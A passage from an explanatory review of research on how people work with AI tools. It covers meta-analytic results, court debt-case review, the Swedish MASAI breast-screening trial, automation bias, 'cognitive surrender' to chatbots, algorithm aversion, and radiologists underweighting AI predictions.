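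Of these four results, only the loss when participants had explanations but no feedback is clearly different from zero. The estimated effect of feedback is 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) across all comparisons and 0.60 (0 to 0.94) across those with explanations. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turns out to be true.

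That may be right, but the evidence is limited. The 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons. It's also correlational, because none of the 74 papers randomly gave some participants feedback and withheld it from others. Experiments with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more motivated participants. The direction of the result still held when the team adjusted for each factor in the original meta-analysis, one at a time.

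But the comparison could understate the effect of feedback. Most papers report one average for the whole session, which combines early cases, before participants have learned much, with later ones. In the three studies for which case-by-case data were available, participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when the task gave them useful clues about when the AI was right.

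Feedback is one way to give participants information they lack. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that many experiments leave out information that even a perfectly rational participant would need. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people had decided badly in some way. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision.

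Hullman and her co-authors illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment. Participants decide whether to book flights, with help from an AI that predicts delays and is right 80% of the time. They lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is late or pass up one that is on time. Nobody tells them how common delays are, and they get no feedback. The imagined researchers count how often participants follow wrong predictions and call this overreliance.

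Whether the participant should follow the AI depends on the missing figure, the share of flights that are late. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and that it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and the participant should not book. If only a tenth are late, the AI correctly flags 8 flights in every 100 but also wrongly flags 18 punctual ones. The chance of a delay is then 8 in 26, or 31%, and the participant should book. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't be said to rely on the AI too much or too little. The imaginary AI also shows a confidence score, but the score's description is too vague to tell her how likely a delay is.

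This criticism applies more to the explanations for poor joint performance than to the scores. If a joint system scored 69% and the AI 73%, the joint system did worse, whatever the participants knew. But the result is weak evidence of how well people could use the same AI if they knew its track record, as someone who works with it every day might. Berger and colleagues point out that some of the studies Hullman's team criticized are also in the meta-analysis, and think its poor average result is partly due to experiments that made learning difficult.

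### Debt cases in Los Angeles

Some more recent experiments use tasks much closer to real work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), the task was to check debt-collection cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. When a person sued over a debt never responds, the court can issue a default judgment for the company that sued if the paperwork meets certain legal requirements. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

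An assistant built on the language model GPT-4.1 assessed whether a case met each of seven requirements and linked its answers to the relevant passages in the court files. In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes for each case.

Students with the assistant were correct on 93.7% of requirements on average, compared with 88.4% for students without it and 92.7% for the assistant alone. They also worked about a quarter faster. They beat the unaided students on all seven requirements and the assistant on six. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, and joint systems in the meta-analysis usually fell short when the AI was the more accurate of the two. However, the students' lead over the assistant was only one percentage point, and Worledge and colleagues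 did not show it to be statistically significant.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because defects were rare. The students in each group made 1,428 judgments (204 case reviews with seven requirements each), and the case failed to meet the requirement in only 89 of them. Someone who approved everything would have been right 93.8% of the time, about the same as the students with the assistant.

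The published rates for each requirement imply that students with the assistant caught about 75 of the 89 defects, compared with 67 for those without it, and wrongly rejected a requirement about half as often. The assistant clearly helped the students. It is less certain that students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone, because the paper compares the two only on accuracy.

One reviewer of the meta-analysis made a similar point, according to *Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour's published record of the review. The reviewer wrote that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare and serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. Vaccaro and her co-authors agreed and recommended weighting errors by severity, but their pooled results aren't weighted this way.

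The students were new to the task and used the assistant for only one session. Court staff are more experienced but have less time, and after months of use they might check the assistant's output less carefully. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, measured results in routine care on a much larger scale. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

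The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes a later analysis, in which the rates were 6.4 and 5.0 and radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI support.

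Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test whether AI support would raise the rate by more than 20%, and it showed that it would not, because the whole interval lies below 1.20. It did not show that AI support lowers the rate, since the interval includes 1.

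Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had still found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but had the standard group's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been 78%. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue. The European panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit.

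MASAI can't show complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. But its baseline was harder to beat than that of most experiments, which compare a person and an AI with one unaided person. In MASAI, the joint system often used one radiologist and did at least as well as two working without AI.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

The relative strength of the person and the AI is the best predictor in the meta-analysis, but there are exceptions in both directions. In one experiment, summaries drafted by an AI and edited by people scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for people working alone, even though the AI alone scored only 4.7. In the other direction, the students in the debt cases may have improved on an assistant that was better than they were.

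How easily an operator can check an output probably matters too. A law student can check the assistant's answer by following a link to the page with the date of the last payment, but someone reading a hotel review has nothing to check the output against. The assistant brought some of its largest gains on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact. On the balance owed, for example, it cut errors by 62%. However, the assistant was also furthest ahead of the unaided students on some of these requirements, so its accuracy may explain the gains as well as its links do.

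A joint system can also succeed without relying on the operator to decide when to trust the AI. In another experiment from the meta-analysis, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to estimate how likely a person was to classify each one correctly. The model classified the images for which it estimated that it was more likely than the person to be correct, and passed the rest to a person. People alone scored 67%, the model alone 75% and the two together 84%. In a third experiment, physical therapists corrected the information an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87% and the two together 93%.

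These two experiments and the one with summaries are the only ones in the meta-analysis that fixed in advance which part of the work the person and the AI would each do. Their pooled result is positive, at 0.22, but the interval of −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to show that dividing the work helps in general. MASAI, which used the AI's score to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist, is stronger evidence that such a procedure can work in practice. A rule like this may be especially useful in screening, because radiologists can wait up to two years to learn that they missed a cancer and so get little prompt feedback that might teach them when to trust the AI.

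## Why do operators accept wrong outputs?

Operators make an error of commission when they act on an AI tool's wrong output, such as by reporting the marked rib shadow in the earlier X-ray example. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the tool did not flag it, such as the unmarked fracture in the same example.

The distinction comes from 1990s research on cockpit automation by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who also introduced the term automation bias. In their best-known experiment, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that the computer was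 very reliable but not perfect, and that the students without it did better. Students with the computer missed events that it failed to announce and followed its recommendations when accurate instruments contradicted them.

Having the aid caused the students' extra omissions. Skitka's project report, *Automation*, rules out general carelessness by comparing the same events on the same tasks with and without the aid. The aid also helped a little on the events it handled correctly. The same comparison can't be made for errors of commission, since a student without a computer has no recommendation to follow.

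Trained pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. When pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that were not there.

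*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small eye-tracking study that provides the clearest evidence on omission errors in medicine. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The test set contained far more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic, but they evidently took the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer.

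### Five mechanisms and how to tell them apart

An operator can arrive at the same wrong answer in several ways, and an error count alone can't distinguish them.

| Mechanism | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced search | The operator accepts the output instead of looking for evidence | Logs show that the operator never opened the contrary evidence |
| Attention elsewhere | Other tasks draw attention away from the AI and from the evidence | Errors rise when the other tasks get harder and fall when there are none |
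| Anchoring | The operator starts from the output and adjusts too little | Estimates shift even toward a number the operator knows is arbitrary |
| Deference | The operator sees the contrary evidence but believes the AI over it | The operator can describe the evidence, and defers less to a source described as less accurate |
| Saving effort | The operator skips a check that would probably not be worth the time | Checking increases when errors become more common or more costly |

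Reduced search is the mechanism closest to the original idea of automation bias. Researchers can detect it by recording which instruments or files an operator consults before accepting an output. But an operator can look straight at a contradictory reading without taking it in, so researchers also have to ask what the operator saw. The pilots' false memories make those answers hard to trust, and the best evidence combines them with the records.

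In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain the acceptance of wrong outputs mainly through attention. Researchers had mostly studied complacency, in people who monitor machines, separately from automation bias, in people who take advice from them. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both sets of experiments and argued that the two overlap. In their model, an operator who has come to expect correct outputs pays less attention to the raw information behind them. This has no bad consequences while the outputs are correct, so each uneventful use strengthens the habit. When the automation eventually fails, the operator lacks the information needed to notice.

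They read the evidence as showing that complacency appears when several tasks compete for an operator's attention. This explanation is easy to test by removing the other tasks. Medical experiments often do this, because a radiologist or pathologist in a study usually judges one image at a time, and wrong outputs still mislead them. Competition from other tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the difficulty of checking the output may matter as much. In the breast-screening study, the readers' gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, which suggests that an output can also redirect attention within a single image.

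Anchoring is easiest to study when the answers are numbers. If an operator's own estimate is I, the AI's is A and the final one is F, the weight w that the operator gave the AI is

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

An operator who first estimates 20, sees an AI output of 40 and settles on 30 has moved halfway toward the output, giving it a weight of 0.5. People typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice. When the adviser is independent and as accurate as the operator, moving halfway is roughly the best policy, so a weight of 0.5 is not evidence of bias. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in the 1970s with numbers irrelevant to the question, which people had no reason to move toward. Experiments with AI outputs rarely include irrelevant numbers, and without them anchoring looks the same as sensible averaging.

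People don't seem to defer only to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Unlike the other mechanisms, saving effort can be the right choice. Suppose checking an output takes two minutes and catches any error, while an undetected error takes an hour to fix. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one output in 30 is wrong. An operator who stops checking a tool with a 1% error rate is using her time well, even though she will occasionally accept a wrong output. If the error rate is 10%, failing to check is complacency. To distinguish the two, researchers need to know the effort required to check, the consequences of an error, and the error rate the operator had reason to expect,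 but few experiments report all three.

### How often do wrong outputs mislead experts?

*Augmentation or erosion?* examines in detail an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories for suspicion of cancer. The researchers made up a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

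| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. The gap is still very large, and even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

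*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) found a much smaller effect using a real model that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task after a two-week break with the model's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Laboratories need this percentage because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumor cells. The study therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one such test.

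Of the 560 estimates made with the model, 38 (7%) changed from correct to incorrect in line with a wrong prediction. As a share of the estimates that were correct at first, this would be higher. In another 29 cases, a correct prediction corrected a wrong estimate. On the 25% question, then, following the model did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

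Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the model. Pathologists vary widely when they estimate tumor cells by eye, and an expert who says 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that did the task twice without the model, so it couldn't measure how often this happens.

Time pressure did not make reversals more common, with 19 among the 280 estimates made under a countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, though this rests on very few cases. There is stronger evidence that the experts relied more on the model under time pressure. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance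 also increased by a statistically significant amount.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weights as anchoring. But the weights are also close to what a sensible person would give an adviser of about her own ability, so they are weak evidence of a bias. Stronger evidence of a problem is that the experts moved toward the prediction even when it was worse than their own estimate, although they moved less. Another paper by the group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), suggests why haste might be harmful. When time was short, the experts were less influenced by whether the AI agreed with their own judgment. This fits both lost attention and saved effort, because a deadline leaves less time for each check.

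*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) had already reported the main results, and the model was a fairly ordinary image detector. The 7% rate is still consistent with an earlier review of several medical specialties, which found that 6% to 11% of consultations with decision aids overturned a correct judgment.

More experienced pathologists relied on the model less, and in Dratsch's experiment more experienced radiologists were misled less often. But experience doesn't reliably protect operators. Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Lower reliance isn't always an advantage either, because an expert who discounts the AI's outputs will also discount correct ones.

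### "Cognitive surrender" to chatbots

A chatbot can supply an explanation along with its answer, and the operator can choose whether to consult it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use this choice on seven short problems for which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

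In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a brief explanation. People with access consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People working alone got 46% of the problems right. Those with access got 71% right when the assistant was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Access raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

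Shaw and Nave call this behavior cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, the deliberate use of a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task. But they measure surrender by whether a participant who consulted the assistant adopted a wrong answer, so someone who studied the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. The experiments therefore demonstrate overreliance, from which Shaw and Nave infer a lack of scrutiny.

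The 80% figure also overstates how much damage the assistant did. Participants consulted it on 53% of the problems where it was set to be wrong and adopted its answer 80% of the time they did, so they adopted a wrong answer on about 42% of those problems. But their accuracy was only 14 points below that of people working alone, so in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they adopted a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway. This is unsurprising because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by intuition.

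A 30-second limit in the second experiment lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how well participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones, 92% compared with 88%. Money and feedback together made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more likely to reject answers, though the experiment can't show which of the two was responsible.

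The paper builds a larger theory on these results, in which AI becomes a "System 3" alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologists call Systems 1 and 2. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the theory captures something important but argues that it faces significant challenges as currently framed. The experimental results don't depend on the theory.

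Shaw and Nave required participants to give an answer, whereas Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

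In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. According to IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro before the paper was peer reviewed, participants across the experiments were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants' confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when nothing was at stake.

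In later experiments, participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, while declining left their pay unchanged. With these stakes, they asked for advice a little less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from about 10% to about 17%. When reminded of the stakes before every question, they also declined more often, but still only 8% of the time with AI, compared with 41% without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, participants declined 35% of questions without the advice and 1% with it, so AI advice can reduce how often people decline even when they haven't asked for it.

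Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move partway toward a human adviser's opinion, whereas his participants seemed to hand over the judgment altogether. The comparison is not quite fair, because his experiments had no human adviser and participants could not choose an answer halfway between a green turtle and a red one. The pathologists, who answered in percentages, did move partway toward the AI.

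### Was it reasonable to follow the AI?

In all of these experiments except the pathology and breast-screening studies, the researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong. One could object that this exaggerates the problem, because people do well to follow a tool that is usually right and can't be blamed for failing to guess that an experimenter has tampered with it.

Suppose an operator gets 80% of yes-or-no cases right and works with an AI whose errors are independent of hers. If the AI is 90% accurate, it is right in 69% of their disagreements (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, compared with 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the operator). If it is 50% accurate, it is right in only 20% of them. When she can't check the answer, she should follow the AI if she expects it to be 90% accurate and overrule it if she expects 50%. Whether following it is a bias therefore depends on the accuracy she had reason to expect, and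 the actual error rate matters only to the extent that she could have known it.

The objection is most damaging to the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't choose the questions and had no obvious way of knowing this. The paper reports that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were frequently right on all but the hardest question, so people had fair grounds to expect a chatbot to know such details. With equal rewards and penalties, answering is better than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. The experiments show that people almost stop saying "I don't know" once an answer is available, but not that this was unreasonable.

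Shaw and Nave's first experiment has a similar weakness. Their assistant was wrong about half the time, yet participants with access to it averaged about 51% correct (71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong), compared with 46% for people without it. Following a very poor assistant didn't lower their overall accuracy, because they found the problems hard themselves. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be adaptive, and Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the key issue is calibration.

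Their third experiment provides stronger evidence. Of the participants who received money and feedback, 64% correctly answered the one problem they had to solve alone, so their own reasoning was more reliable than the assistant, which was right half the time. They could have learned this from the feedback, and checking an answer took only simple reasoning, but they still accepted 58% of the wrong answers they saw. However, they had only seven problems to learn from, and people who found the problems difficult may have been more likely to consult the assistant.

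Dratsch's radiologists had a different reason to trust the suggestions, because the researchers had made the first ten correct to build that trust. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after repeated correct operation, when the operator has seen no errors. Accepting wrong advice at that point shows how vulnerable a joint system becomes after a run of correct outputs, but it is weak evidence that the operator has misjudged the tool.

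Even so, a wrong output may be no less likely to mislead people in ordinary work. Planting many errors in an experiment raises the number of mistakes operators make, but it also gives them more chances to become suspicious. With a tool that is wrong once in a hundred cases, they would accept far fewer wrong outputs in total but might well accept a larger share of them. If the very experienced radiologists had reacted the same way to a tool with a 5% error rate, their overall accuracy would have been about 80%, compared with 71% at the experiment's rate of 30%. Their accuracy for patients with a wrong suggestion would have been 45.5% at either rate.

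The breast-screening result is harder to judge. If an AI rarely misses a cancer, an unmarked mammogram is less likely to contain one, so a rational reader will want stronger evidence before recalling the woman. This will cause some loss of sensitivity on the cancers the AI misses. A drop from 71% to 39% seems too steep for this to be the only cause, but with ten readers and an unusually difficult set of cases, the result is inconclusive.

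The criticism that errors were planted largely does not apply to the pathology experiment, because the model made the mistakes itself. Mistakes were still common, as the model was highly accurate on only about half of the images. The experiment provides better evidence of how far experts move toward an output than of how often this overturns a correct judgment, because the estimates were made two weeks apart.

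The flight-simulator experiment is the strongest evidence that people check less than they reasonably could, even though its participants were students. The instruments were accurate and in plain view, and students without a computer handled the same events while doing the same tasks. The students with a computer could therefore have checked the instruments more than they did. The pilots' false memories are also hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort, because a person who knowingly skips a check has no reason to remember seeing its result.

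Operators may accept wrong outputs even after being warned to expect errors. In a randomized trial covered by *Augmentation or erosion?*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions. Half of them received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The errors misled physicians despite their training, but the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm, because every physician had taken it.

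## Why do operators reject or misweigh correct outputs?

Operators also reject correct outputs, and in some settings they do this far more often than they accept wrong ones. In the knee MRI study, radiologists overrode the AI 238 times when it was right, but switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one only 21 times. An operator may have learned to ignore a tool because most of its alarms are false, or may dislike taking advice from a machine. Others may take the output seriously but give it the wrong weight, and some hardly use the tool at all.

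### False alarms and base rates

Suppose an AI screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, so it clears 90% of the 9,900 people without it and wrongly flags the other 990. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms (about 8%) are true, even though the AI classifies 90% of people correctly.

Healthy people outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them makes most alarms false. Detecting more of the sick people hardly changes this, as the table shows.

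| Change to the example | Alarms per 10,000 people | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | 8% |
| Sensitivity rises to 99% | 1,089 | 9% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 189 | 48% |
| 10% of the people have the disease | 1,800 | 50% |

An operator who investigates every alarm in the original example will find nothing eleven times out of twelve. There is a 42% chance that her first ten alarms will all be false. Ignoring an alarm saves time and usually does no harm, and if she ignores a true one, she may not find out for months. So she learns to ignore alarms, a pattern often called the cry-wolf effect.

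The alarms are still informative. A person the AI flags has an 8% chance of having the disease, compared with about 0.1% for a person it clears. If missing a case does more than twelve times as much harm as checking an alarm, the operator should check every alarm. That is clearly the case for cancer, but may not be for a minor machine fault. An operator who responds to only 8% of alarms because only 8% are true, but can't tell which, will miss 92% of the sick people the AI flagged.

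Base rates matter for real devices too. An AI stethoscope detects heart failure with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80%, according to Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*. If 1% of patients had heart failure, about 4% of its alarms would be true. In a later trial with British family doctors, about a third of its alarms were true, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. If the device was as accurate in the trial as in the earlier study, roughly 10% of the patients examined with it had heart failure. The doctors were probably using it mainly on patients they already suspected of having a heart problem.

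### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, often their own, with a bonus for accuracy. People who had first seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen the model outperform the person.

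Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. They moved further toward the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's were much more willing to use a model before they had seen it err. Logg's team also mostly compared the algorithm with advice from other people, and the preference for it weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. An experienced operator who sees a tool's mistakes every week is more like Dietvorst's participants after they had seen the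 model err, so laypeople's appreciation of algorithms is a poor guide to how she will react.

A more recent experiment with a language model fits this account. Fu and Hanaki (2024, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*) had students estimate how much of a fake news article a person had written. The students relied more on advice from ChatGPT, and from language experts, than on advice from other students, so they may have been responding to apparent expertise rather than to whether the adviser was a machine.

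*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the effect of the label alone on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly labelled the proposed mark as coming from a colleague or from an AI. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the work deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

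The teachers corrected the harsh mark less when it was labelled as the AI's than when it was labelled as a colleague's, the opposite of what aversion to AI would predict. Their own marks were on average 1.59 points away from the fair mark with the AI label and 1.39 with the colleague label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, this distance was 0.30 points (22%) larger with the AI label. For the lenient mark, the label made no statistically significant difference.

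On a scale from −5 to +5, these teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0. An operator's stated distrust of AI is therefore a poor guide to how often she will overrule it.

The paper's result is more convincing than its explanation. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because they credited the AI with more ability, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions. The experiment included only wrong marks, so it can't show whether the AI label would have made teachers reject correct ones.

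### Too little weight on the AI

Operators can also give an AI too little weight without disliking it. The best evidence comes from the experiment with 227 radiologists by Rajpurkar's group, which also provided the data for Yu and colleagues' analysis. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment in full.

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Depending on the condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results), or both. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so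 that they would be less likely to remember the AI's earlier predictions.

Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists also had the clinical history, while the AI had analyzed only the X-ray.

Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it. The radiologists didn't ignore the predictions, since the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's fell by 18%. They also took about 4% longer per patient with the predictions.

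Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability. The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Their model is

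log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. An ideal reader gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own reading (d = 1). The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved (b = 0.26) and their own reading close to full weight (d = 0.88).

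Suppose a radiologist thinks the chance of pneumonia is 50%, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by nine. An ideal reader would raise the probability to 90%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it only to about 64%.

In a survey afterward, only 16% of the radiologists called the tool inaccurate, and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

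In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), co-author Alex Moehring compared the radiologists with people who checked facts in another of his experiments. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode AI answers given with 95% confidence, and they did worse than the AI alone on cases where its confidence was very high. Their main error was overconfidence in their own information, while the radiologists judged their own readings about right but undervalued the AI. Telling fact-checkers how accurate the AI is would therefore not correct their exaggerated view of their own accuracy.

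### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues find a second error that explains why an uncertain AI made the radiologists perform worse. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Underweighting can't explain the harm, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction and so should still do better than without it.

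For example, suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 40%. The AI analyzes the same shadow and gives 30%. Because 30% is well above the 10% base rate, the radiologist treats the output as new evidence for the condition. With the weights estimated in the experiment, she would raise her probability to about 50%. But her original estimate already accounts for the shadow. If the AI has detected nothing else, its lower figure gives her no reason to raise her estimate and may be a reason to lower it.

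The radiologists' readings show this pattern. The table groups them by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent but otherwise reasoned perfectly. A negative change means the AI made the radiologists more accurate.

| If the radiologist treated the AI as independent, she would | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Move in the right direction, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
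| Move in the right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Move in the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel, which is why the AI had no effect on average.

The researchers did not preregister the comparison of models behind this explanation, so it deserves more caution than the experimental results. They did rule out one alternative, that radiologists readily raise their estimates but avoid lowering them for fear of liability. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, the radiologists lowered their estimates and became more accurate. It's unclear how the radiologists could have done much better. They had read about the AI's accuracy and seen fifty examples of its output, but to combine its readings with their own properly, they would have needed to know how often its errors coincided with theirs.

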